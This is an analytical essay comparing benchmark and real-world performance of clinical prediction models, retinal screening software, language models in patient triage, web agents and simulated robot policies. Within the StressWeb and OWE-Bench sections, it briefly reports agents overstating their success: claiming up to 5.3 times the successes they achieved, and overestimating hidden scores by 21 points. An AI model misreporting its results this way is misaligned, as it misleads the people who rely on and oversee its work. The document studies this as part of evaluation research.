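Most of the studies below use three other measures. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the model doesn't flag. Both depend on the score at which the model flags someone, but the area under the curve (AUC) does not. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

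None of these measures gives the share of alarms that are correct, which doctors call the positive predictive value (PPV). If π is the share of patients who have the disease, then

$$\mathrm{PPV}=\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi}{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi+(1-\text{specificity})(1-\pi)}$$

If a model has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 95 percent, 91 percent of its alarms are correct where 35 percent of patients have the disease, but only 49 percent are correct where 5 percent have it. A much larger share of a model's alarms can therefore be false in a hospital than on a benchmark, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, because the benchmark contained a higher proportion of sick patients.

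### Small average losses and large differences between sites

Most published drops in performance on outside data are modest. Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022), in *Radiology artificial intelligence*, reviewed 535 studies of deep learning in radiology from 2015 to 2019. For 77 of these studies, they could compare a model's performance on data from its original source and on data from elsewhere. Performance fell by 6 percent on average, and 60 of the 77 studies reported a drop of 10 percent or less. The largest drop was 44 percent, and one model improved by 4 percent. The average combines different measures, so it is only a rough guide. It is also weak evidence about live use, since 98 percent of the 535 studies were retrospective.

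*Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues, 2025) combined 45 studies of software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. For research systems, sensitivity was 0.066 lower in clinical settings than on benchmarks. For commercial systems, it was 0.077 lower. The commercial drop was 8.1 percent of the benchmark value, which implies that sensitivity fell from about 95 percent to 87 percent. At those rates, the commercial software would miss about 125 of every 1,000 bleeds instead of about 50.

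The cause of this loss is unclear because the meta-analysis compared groups of studies that differed in their software, patients, scanners and reference diagnoses, instead of following the same systems from benchmark to clinic. For epidural bleeding, which occurs between the skull and the brain's outer lining, the sensitivity of commercial systems fell by 0.134. A different mix of bleeds can't explain that fall, because it occurred within a single type, but only four commercial studies reported sensitivity for epidural bleeding.

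Performance can differ between sites by much more than the average loss of eight points. Alhasan and colleagues list three evaluations of software from one company, Aidoc, with sensitivities of 89 percent in the United States, 87 percent in Switzerland and 68 percent in Austria. Specificity was between 94 and 97 percent in all three. The evaluations may have used different versions of the software, but a hospital that expected the average loss could still have seen a much larger one.

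Less accurate software can still save time. Alhasan and colleagues report that the average time from a patient's arrival to a treatment decision fell from 92 minutes to 68 with AI. Individual products saved between 5 and 12 minutes when time was measured from the scan rather than arrival. These figures compare results with earlier practice, so other changes at the hospitals may have contributed.

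### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a model that repeatedly scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations, 7 percent of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18 percent of all hospitalizations. These figures imply that about one alert in eight was correct.

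At the time, the researchers explained the gap by how Epic had labeled sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of them says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, which don't capture its onset in a way that matters to patients. If so, the two AUCs measure success at different tasks, and much of the gap may have existed before the model reached a new hospital.

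*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra et al., 2024) showed how much the timing of predictions matters by changing only which of the model's predictions counted, using data from 77,582 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until the patient left hospital | **0.87** | 79% | 16% |
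| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85 percent of the sepsis cases, doctors showed suspicion by ordering antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test before the patient met the formal criteria. A model that uses such orders as inputs can score well by detecting that a doctor is already worried, a problem researchers call label leakage. Its alerts then add little, because they follow the doctor's own suspicion.

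This is stronger evidence about cause than the brain-bleed comparison, because the model, patients and hospital stayed the same. But earlier predictions also use less data, so some of the fall would occur even without leakage. Doctors may also order a lactate test for other reasons. When Kamran and colleagues ignored tests and used only antibiotics and fluids as the cutoff, the AUC was 0.55, still close to guessing.

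The choice of label also affects the measured accuracy of the second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the model silently on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts and scored the same predictions against three official definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.94 under the definition that US hospitals use for quality reporting, 0.89 under Sepsis-3, the usual research definition, and 0.85 under the one for public health surveillance. The difference of 0.09 between the highest and lowest is larger than the change in AUC from many moves between hospitals.

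Measured accuracy also depends on the mix of patients. Under Sepsis-3, the AUC was 0.89 for all visits but 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department. In about two-thirds of the visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and very few of those patients had sepsis. They are easy to tell apart from the seriously ill, so including them raises the overall AUC without helping a doctor on a ward.

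Even so, the second version of Epic's model is one of the clearest cases of a model performing about as well in use as its developer had reported. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong and colleagues tested it in live use on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. The first version scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. Each health system had adjusted the new model to its own past records before using it, which probably helped, though the study did not test an unadjusted version for comparison.

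Live alerts can make a model look more accurate than it is, because an alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the Sepsis-3 definition. Wong and colleagues checked whether recorded sepsis became more common after the new model arrived and found that it didn't. The silent test in Massachusetts, where doctors never saw the scores, gave an AUC within the same range, which makes such inflation a less likely explanation.

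Two practical problems remain despite the good AUCs. First, to catch 60 percent of the sepsis cases, one site had to raise an alert at a score of 14 and another at 37, so a hospital can't safely copy another's setting. At those settings, only 13 to 26 percent of the flagged patients had sepsis. Second, the results leave out patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour, before a blood count was available, because the model can't score them reliably. These patients made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases at the University of Michigan, and counting them as missed lowers the sensitivity there from 60 percent to 42. A hospital that wants to know how many of its sepsis cases the model will catch needs the lower figure, although one could argue that no early warning was possible for these patients.

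The accuracy studies don't measure the effect on patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* quotes Epic's reply that hospitals with other workflows had published evidence of better patient outcomes with the first version. Outcomes could improve even with a low AUC if the alerts lead staff to look at some patients sooner. But alerts can also come too late to help. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. Correct alerts from the second version of Epic's model came a median of 1.9 to 10.3 hours before patients met that definition, depending on the site. They came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that anyone actually suspected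 sepsis, so many could still have been useful.

### Drift inside one institution

A model can also lose accuracy without moving to another hospital. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical systems at one large healthcare organization for 18 to 24 months after deployment. Nobody changed the models or their alert thresholds during that time. The table compares the systems' performance before deployment with that from the seventh month onward.

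| System | AUC before | AUC later | Calibration slope before | Calibration slope later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration on the ward | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| C: outpatient diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| D: risk from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

Calibration is the agreement between predicted and actual risk. If a model gives 100 patients a 20 percent risk, about 20 of them should have the outcome. Researchers usually check this by fitting a line between the log odds of the predicted risk p and those of the actual risk r:

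$$\ln\frac{r}{1-r}=a+b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A perfectly calibrated model has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. System A later had an intercept of −0.36 and a slope of 0.71. If both come from the same fitted line, patients with predicted risks of 80 percent and 5 percent had actual risks of about 65 percent and 8 percent. A hospital that sends a doctor whenever the predicted risk passes a fixed level would send doctors to too many or too few patients, even if the model still ranked patients fairly well.

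Calibration got worse before the AUC did. In the first six months, system A's AUC fell by only 0.01, while its calibration slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88. This may be why Dutta and colleagues saw no drift in the sepsis model. They tracked how well it separated patients, and only for five and a half months.

Kopanitsa compared two possible causes, changes in the patients and changes in workflow. In all four systems, calibration was worse in periods when more of the model's inputs were missing, and in three of them it was clearly worse when data arrived late. On the wards, the missing inputs were often recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes. Patient demographics had almost no relationship with calibration. These results point to workflow, but the evidence is correlational and comes from four systems at one organization. A hospital under strain might both record data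 late and treat patients differently.

A model can also appear to drift because its alerts work. If an alert leads doctors to treat a patient early and the patient recovers, the alert will look like a false alarm in the records. Kopanitsa acknowledges this problem, but it is unlikely to explain all of the decline, because system D, which only displayed a risk estimate to radiology staff, had the largest fall in AUC.

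### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye. Doctors can often prevent the resulting loss of vision if they find the damage early. Screening for it seemed well suited to software. *From validation to public health impact* (Chen and Chen, 2026) points out that screening uses standardized photographs and ends in a clear decision about whether to refer the patient to a specialist.

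Early tests went well. *Use of artificial intelligence in ophthalmology* describes a system that Ting and colleagues developed in a project with 494,661 retinal images and tested on 11 groups of patients from different ethnic backgrounds. Its sensitivity was 90.5 percent and its specificity was 91.6 percent. In 2018, US regulators approved IDx-DR, which makes the diagnosis without a specialist.

Thailand had a strong reason to try such software, because its health ministry wanted to screen 60 percent of the country's about 4.5 million people with diabetes every year and there were only 200 retinal specialists. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* compared an algorithm with human graders on 25,326 stored images from the national screening programme. All of the images were gradable, meaning clear enough for a diagnosis.

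Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, then watched the software in use in 11 Thai clinics and interviewed the nurses who used it. Poor lighting made some of the photographs unusable. The test on stored images couldn't have revealed this problem, because it contained no unusable images. The researchers saw for themselves that the equipment and the room caused it. However, they set out to study how the software fitted into the clinics' work, not to measure its accuracy.

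A fair evaluation would also compare the software with the care that patients would otherwise get. Before the software arrived, nurses assessed the photographs first and then sent them to an ophthalmologist for review. Beede and colleagues found that the nurses varied in their ability to assess the photographs, although most felt comfortable looking for signs of the disease.

Later studies of live use show little loss of accuracy on gradable images. Chen and Chen cite a pooled analysis of 34 real-world studies that found a sensitivity of 94 percent and a specificity of 89 percent on these images. *Diagnostic test accuracy of artificial intelligence in screening for referable diabetic retinopathy* (2023) included only prospective studies and found a sensitivity of 95.3 percent and a specificity of 92.0 percent per patient. These figures are about as good as the early ones on stored images,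 though they come from different systems and patients.

A screening programme's sensitivity also depends on what the clinic does when a patient's photographs are unusable. Let u be the share of patients whose photographs are unusable, and s the sensitivity among the rest. Assume that diseased eyes are as likely as others to give unusable images. If the clinic takes no further action on those images, its sensitivity is (1 − u)s. If it refers all of those patients to a specialist, its sensitivity is (1 − u)s + u. When u is 20 percent and s is 94 percent, sensitivity is 75 percent without referral and 95 percent with it.

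The table applies this to 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease (an invented figure), using the pooled specificity of 89 percent.

| Patients with unusable images | Diseased patients referred | Diseased patients missed | Healthy patients referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the results | 75 of 80 (94%) | 5 | 79 of 720 |
| Not referred | 75 of 100 (75%) | 25 | 79 of 900 |
| All referred | 95 of 100 (95%) | 5 | 259 of 900 |

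The software makes the same decisions in every row. Referring everyone with an unusable image finds 20 more people with the disease, but it raises referrals from 154 to 354, which could overwhelm a country with 200 retinal specialists. If only half of the patients referred for unusable images attend, the programme finds 85 of the 100 cases instead of 95.

Diseased eyes may be more likely to give unusable images. Chen and Chen note that cataracts, small pupils and old age make photographs harder to read and may be more common among people who already have poor access to care. If 30 percent of diseased eyes gave unusable images and those patients were not referred, sensitivity would be 66 percent. Chen and Chen recommend that programmes report the share of unusable images for each site, camera and group of patients. Retaking a photograph, or widening the pupil with eye drops first, might give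 a usable image in some cases.

Radiology has a similar problem. *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* (Shelmerdine, Martin and colleagues, 2022) tested a commercial system on 300 X-rays from mock examinations. The system was right on 79.5 percent of the X-rays it could interpret and 68.7 percent of the full set. Radiologists averaged about 85 percent on both. The full-set comparison is somewhat harsh because it included body parts that the system's makers had never certified it to read.

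*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a later national study in Thailand, tested the software on 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020. The software was 94.7 percent accurate at identifying sight-threatening disease. About 32 percent of the patients were referred for eye disease, an unusable image or poor vision. Regional specialists also checked every image. The study shows that the software could work in Thai clinics when combined with referrals for unusable images and specialist review.

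Some results look like failures only because the disease is rare. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Grading of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care* (Kanagasingam, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) tested a system on 193 patients. The system flagged 17, of whom only two had disease serious enough to refer, so 88 percent of its alarms were false. But it correctly cleared 176 of the 191 patients without such disease, a specificity of 92 percent, which is about what Ting and colleagues had found. The system seems to have been as specific as expected, and most of its alarms were false because only about one patient in a hundred needed a referral. Two cases are too few to give a useful estimate of its sensitivity.

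Specificity is lower in other clinics. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* (2026) covers 1,051 patients who had routine screening in 2025. The software flagged all 25 who needed a referral, though with so few cases its true sensitivity could be as low as 86 percent. Its specificity was 76 percent. About a third of the 246 false alarms were for patients with mild disease, whom a stricter doctor might have wanted to see anyway.

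Accurate screening prevents blindness only if patients then get treatment. Chen and Chen describe a randomized trial in Rwanda in which AI assessment increased the share of patients who took up a referral, and another in which it led more young people to complete an eye examination. A 2026 meta-analysis they cite also found that more patients took up referrals, but with low certainty, and suggests that much of the benefit came from changes to the clinics' procedures. Few studies have followed patients through to treatment and measured their sight.

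### Which results get published?

The published drops may be smaller than the real ones. Researchers whose model fails at another hospital may decide not to publish, and journals may be less interested in such results. Kelly and colleagues suspect a bias of this kind, because a large majority of the studies they reviewed reported small drops. Only 169 of the 535 studies tested a model on outside data, and a team that expects a bad result can skip the test.

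Selective publication could also exaggerate the problem. A product that fails in hundreds of hospitals makes a more interesting paper than one that works as advertised, and a hospital whose staff complain about false alarms has more reason to investigate. The first Epic model may have received attention for this reason. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for the model's AUC in external studies, yet 0.63 became the standard example. Abdelqader and colleagues still used it to illustrate failure in deployment six months after Wong and colleagues published the better results for the second version.

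Inflated starting scores also make drops look larger. Abdelqader and colleagues cite a review of 232 prediction models for COVID-19 that rated almost all of them at high or unclear risk of bias. If flawed methods inflated a model's original score, a later study may find a drop even though the patients, equipment and workflow have not changed. Luck can also inflate a score. If a developer tests 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the highest score, that score is probably partly luck, and the model will tend to do worse on any new data.

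It is hard to say which bias is larger, and the answer probably differs between research models and famous products. Unpublished failures are likely more common among the research models that Kelly and colleagues reviewed, since most never reached a clinic where others could check them. Kelly and colleagues suggest registering trials and publishing protocols in advance, which would let readers see how many tests never produced a published result.

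## Do tests of language models, agents and robots match the conditions of use?

People who use a language model write their own questions, choose what to mention and decide what to do with the answer. Agents, which are language models that operate websites and other software, also have to handle pages that change while they work, and robots have to handle moved objects and delayed commands. Robustness benchmarks now cover all of these systems, but most use variation that researchers invented, as ImageNet-C does, instead of variation sampled from use.

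### Reworded questions and shuffled answers

The usual robustness test for a language model changes a question without changing its meaning. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) prepared 24 versions of each question, varying the wording, the preceding worked examples, the randomness of the model's answering, and noise such as random strings or tabs in place of spaces. They chose these changes to resemble what ordinary users type but did not sample them from users' messages, so a developer can use such a test to learn whether a model is sensitive to stray tabs, but not how often users type them.

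Some tests introduce variations that have no counterpart in use. Shuffling the answer options of a medical question is one example, because patients don't arrive with a list of options. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 175 multiple-choice questions from a medical journal, all of which clinicians agreed required the accompanying image. GPT-5 got 66 percent right with the image and 38 percent without it, although guessing among the five options would give 20 percent. Shuffling the options lowered the score without the image to 32 percent, a difference of ten questions, and raised the score with the image to 71 percent.

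These results are more useful as evidence about the benchmark. A model that answers image questions without the image must be using something else, such as memorized questions or familiar wrong options, and that part of its performance may not carry over to new patients. The score is also somewhat arbitrary. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones, GPT-5's score with the image rose from 66 to 91 percent.

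### A trial with 1,298 members of the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, used real people as the source of variation in their test. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about people at home with symptoms and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions that could explain each scenario. The underlying illnesses ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain.

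The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups talked to a language model, one to GPT-4o, one to Llama 3 and one to Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group between August and October 2024. Participants chose a level of care and named the conditions they thought relevant. The named conditions counted as correct if they included at least one from the doctors' list.

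The researchers also gave each scenario directly to the models, with no person involved. The table shows those results and how often a model mentioned a relevant condition at some point in its conversations with participants.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone: named a relevant condition | 94.7% | **99.2%** | 90.8% |
| Alone: chose the right level of care | **64.7%** | 48.8% | 55.5% |
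| With a participant: mentioned a relevant condition | 65.7% | 67.0% | **73.2%** |

Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2 percent. The control group chose the right level of care about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies a success rate somewhat under half. Command R+ was the weakest of the three models at naming conditions on its own but mentioned a relevant one most often in conversation with participants, though the margins of error in conversation overlap.

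Communication problems in both directions reduced accuracy. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and the participant supplied more later in only seven of those. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. Small differences in wording could also greatly change the advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar terms, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

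Bean and colleagues then checked whether a benchmark would have predicted these failures. They took 236 questions about the same medical conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions. The models' scores on these questions were largely uncorrelated with how participants did. In several cases, models scored above 80 percent on the benchmark while participants succeeded less than 20 percent of the time.

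Replacing the participants with a language model that played the patient didn't work much better. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, nearly twice as often as the real ones. They were also too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. Simulated patients were also no better at naming conditions in the scenarios where people did well than in the others.

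The trial is closer to real use than any of the tests above, but it isn't a deployment. The participants were not ill, and they worked from a complete written description, which was probably easier than noticing and describing their own symptoms. But someone with real chest pain would have more reason to read the answer carefully. The models are also more than two years old. Newer ones may generate better questions, which would address one of the two failures, though Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether benchmark gains will carry over to users.

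### Where the 61 points went

The fall from about 95 percent to 34 mixes several causes. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, used data from the trial to separate them. They treat the gap between benchmark performance R_B and deployment performance R_D as a sum of contributions, one for each assumption a that holds in the benchmark and fails in use:

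$$R_D(f)-R_B(f)=\sum_a \Gamma_a$$

To estimate each contribution Γ, they dropped the assumptions one at a time and measured accuracy at naming conditions after each step.

| Who writes, how, and who decides | Accuracy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors write one full prompt, the model decides | 95% | |
| Patients write one prompt, the model decides | 83% | 12 |
| Patients write over several turns, the model decides | 64% | 19 |
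| Patients write over several turns and decide for themselves | 34% | 30 |

Each change's contribution depends on the order of the steps, because one change can alter the effect of another. As an invented example, suppose the models would have scored 90 percent in conversations of several turns based on the doctors' wording. If the extra turns were added first, they would account for 5 points of the drop and the patients' wording for 26. The total would still be 31 points, because the score falls from 95 to 64 percent in either order.

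Raman and colleagues call the first two assumptions task assumptions, because a developer can test them using conversations alone. They hold if the benchmark and the deployment produce the same distribution of prompts and responses. Whether patients act on the model's answer is an outcome assumption, which cannot be tested with conversations alone. A benchmark made of real patients' conversations would have given a score of 64 percent instead of 95, removing 31 points of the 61-point overstatement. The other 30 points come from what people do with the answer, which can only be measured by a test that includes people.

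The even split between the two kinds of assumption also depends on their order, and Raman and colleagues put the human decision last. Participants kept 34 of every 64 correct answers from the model. If they would have kept the same share after a perfect prompt, putting the human decision first would lower accuracy from 95 percent to 50.5 percent. People's decisions would then account for 44.5 percentage points of the gap and the questions for 16.5, so better questions would close about a quarter of it. They describe the method as a rough way to rank assumptions for testing and do not expect the figures from this one trial to generalize.

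They propose that the makers of a benchmark once fill in a short form called a BenchmarkCard. It records who wrote the examples, whether each example contains all the information needed, whether there is one turn or several, whether the model's output counts as the final decision, and what outcome the score measures. A hospital or company would then mark which answers hold for its own use. For the medical trial, the card would record that doctors wrote the examples and that the model made the decision. A service for patients would mark that neither holds for its use.

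Staged evaluation then turns the failed assumptions into a series of tests. After comparing the card with the deployment, the buyer collects a small sample of real queries and conversations and measures how much accuracy falls on them. If it falls a lot, the developer improves the model before the evaluation continues. The buyer then ranks the outcome assumptions, using published evidence where it exists, and runs behavioural studies or randomized trials only for the important ones that remain uncertain. Drug testing follows a similar order, with small, cheap trials before large ones.

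The obvious objection is cost, but Raman and colleagues reply that the early stages need only a few samples from the deployment. A few samples seem enough to find a 12-point loss, but less so a two-point one. Raman and colleagues have not yet tested whether the cards change anyone's decisions. A card also lists which conditions differ but not how often each occurs, so it can show that the benchmark gives a condition the wrong weight but not what the right weight is.

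### Agents on disturbed web pages

*StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that use websites on 149 tasks, such as filling in forms and filtering search results, across ten artificial sites. It runs every task on a clean site and under six disturbances. Two alter what the agent perceives, one by rotating and moving elements on the page and the other by cluttering the underlying code. Two make actions unreliable, one through pop-up windows and the other by making clicks and typing fail 35 percent of the time. The last two make some buttons need a double click, one with a notice explaining this and the other without.

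Real websites have pop-ups, shifting layouts and failed clicks, but Bai and colleagues chose how often these occur in their tests. They call the disturbances "controlled abstractions". The table gives the percentage of checkpoints passed by five of the eight models, all from 2025, and by computer science graduate students.

| | Clean | Pop-ups | Double click, with notice | Double click, no notice |
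|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | **61.4** | **50.3** | 38.3 | **33.7** |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.3 | 49.0 | **39.4** | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.5 | 45.2 | 31.6 | 25.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 55.5 | 39.8 | 29.0 | 23.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0 | 42.3 | 39.0 | 28.9 |
| People | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The top two models on clean sites are also the top two on average, so a buyer who wants only the best model would seldom choose wrongly. The order below them depends on how much weight each disturbance gets. Opus 4.5 is fifth on clean sites but second when a notice explains the double click. Averaged over all six disturbances, it beats Sonnet 4.5 by half a point, but without the two double-click conditions it trails by almost two points. Those conditions make up a third of the disturbed tests, though few ordinary websites require double clicks.

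The agents' losses on disturbed pages mostly reflect poor robustness, because the disturbances made the tasks only somewhat harder for people. The students passed every checkpoint in every condition, and even the worst condition only raised their average from 7.0 steps to 10.3.

Part of the loss may come from the limit of 100 steps per task. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 79.8 steps on clean sites and 97.7 when buttons needed an unexplained double click, so many of its runs must have ended at or near the limit. With more steps, an agent might have worked out that it needed to double-click, though the extra steps would matter in deployment. Bai and colleagues also found that under some disturbances, agents reported up to 5.3 times as many successes as they achieved, which would matter in deployment too.

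### Tests drawn from real work

Another approach takes its tasks from work people already do. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has models attempt its own staff's tasks and grades the results by the standard it applies to employees. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round with six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, 65 percent.

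In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a gap between their successors. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher. Neither met the employee standard on any task. The two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so someone choosing between them by the index would have had no reason to prefer either.

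A single index can hide such differences because it averages over different skills. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee shows that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trailed by 164 to 167 on the part that covers software engineering.

Real tasks don't settle the ranking either, because organizations do different work. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write that they chose fields where they expect the most advanced models to be most valuable, and that GPT-6.2 Astra is weak at software engineering. Epoch's tasks come from one small research organization and match its conditions better than any public benchmark could, but a law firm should not expect the same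 17-point difference.

The difference does not measure robustness either. Epoch's tasks have no undisturbed version for comparison, so a low score may mean that the work is hard, that the model copes badly with messy instructions, or both. Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) come closer to separating these explanations in *OWE-Bench*. They gave agents 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft or speeding up a database, along with cases on which to try out their solutions. Where possible, they scored each finished solution by the same rule on the provided cases and on hidden ones, so that only the cases differed between the two scores.

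On average, solutions scored 18 points lower on the hidden cases, and the agents overestimated their hidden scores by 21 points. Gemini 4 Argon's solutions dropped by 35 points. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest absolute score, at 54.6 percent, but the absolute scores are a weaker guide to ordinary engineering because Cole and colleagues rejected tasks on which leading agents already did well. The hidden cases are ones that an engineer would expect from the task description. This is a sensible standard, but it does not provide a sample of the conditions that a finished aircraft or database later meets.

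### Robots in simulation

Testing robots in the real world is slow and expensive, so most robustness tests use simulators. Two recent ones build on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated household tasks on which the best policies (the models that control robots) now succeed more than 95 percent of the time. *LIBERO-MOR*, the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, has 22 disturbances. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) has 42, of which 22 are in place before the robot starts and 20 occur while it works. Each altered task in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* was reviewed six times to check that it was still possible. Both sets of disturbances are invented, and neither benchmark includes data on how often a working robot meets each one.

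Across 17 policies, disturbances during the task lowered success by an average of 26.5 percentage points. They also changed how some policies ranked. FastWAM outperformed π0.5 in ordinary runs, with 97.8 percent success against 93.3 percent, but fell behind it when disturbances occurred during the task, with 70.1 percent against 73.8 percent. The timing of a disturbance also mattered, though neither timing was consistently harder. LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7 percent of runs when an object's target location was changed before the start, but in only 29.2 percent when the location moved during the task. With camera changes, it succeeded in 6.3 percent of runs when the change came before the start and 60.8 percent when it came during the task.

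Weighting every test in *LIBERO-MOR* equally gives vision almost half the weight, but this hardly changes the average. The seven policies kept 57.8 percent of their undisturbed success, compared with about 60 percent if the benchmark's five areas (vision, instructions, the robot's sense of its own position, commands and the physical scene) counted equally. Weights chosen for a particular deployment site could change the average more, because policies kept about 70 percent of their success when some commands failed to arrive but only 48 percent when commands arrived late.

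In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, the ranking of MolmoAct2 and LingBot-VA depends on how much each category of disturbance counts. On disturbances present from the start, MolmoAct2 leads with a success rate of 71.2 percent to LingBot-VA's 68.7. These disturbances fall into six categories of very unequal size, and if each category counted equally, LingBot-VA would lead by 76.0 percent to 65.6. Most of the reversal comes from the only disturbance in the execution category, under which LingBot-VA succeeded 86.7 percent of the time and MolmoAct2 never did.

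Benchmarks can also give different results for what sounds like the same disturbance. With reworded instructions in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell only from 97.1 percent to about 95. In *LIBERO-MOR*, it fell by about a third under changes of wording that included paraphrases and typing errors. The tasks, the rewordings and the software around the policy all differ, and any of them could be responsible. A buyer therefore can't assume that a policy robust to rewording in one test will be robust to it in another, let alone in a real kitchen.

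The best evidence for testing robots in simulation is a direct comparison with real-world results. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) built 120 simulated tabletop tasks and tested policies trained only on data from real robots. It compared the results with RoboArena, a real-world benchmark that ranks policies by Elo score, the type of rating used in chess. The two rankings matched exactly, with a rank correlation of 1.00.

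The match covered only four policies. Four policies can be ranked in 24 ways, so a random ranking would match about 4 percent of the time. That makes luck an unlikely explanation, but the ranking also follows release order, from PaliGemma in 2024 to π0.5 in 2025. Any benchmark on which newer models do better would have produced the same ranking. The ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.68, and with four policies the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.8 to 0.99. Elo scores also don't measure success rates, so the comparison can't show whether π0.5's 28 percent in simulation is close to its success rate on real tables.

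Yang and colleagues also varied the conditions in two simple tasks. π0.5 succeeded at least 90 percent of the time under every change of lighting, 85 percent when they moved the external camera and 60 percent when they moved the camera on the robot's wrist. The wrist-camera result is a good reason to fix that camera firmly, though the test includes no measurements of how far wrist cameras shift in use. The objects' starting positions also came from round-number ranges of 10, 20 and 30 centimetres rather than from records of where people leave such objects.

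### Does robustness come with mastery?

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue roughly that robustness follows from competence, which would make much of this testing unnecessary. They ran nine openly available models on 100 questions from each of six datasets, in the 24 versions described above, and counted a model as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer to all 24. Average accuracy explained 92.4 percent of the variation in robustness. They conclude that models are already reliable enough to deploy on tasks they have mastered, and that researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness.

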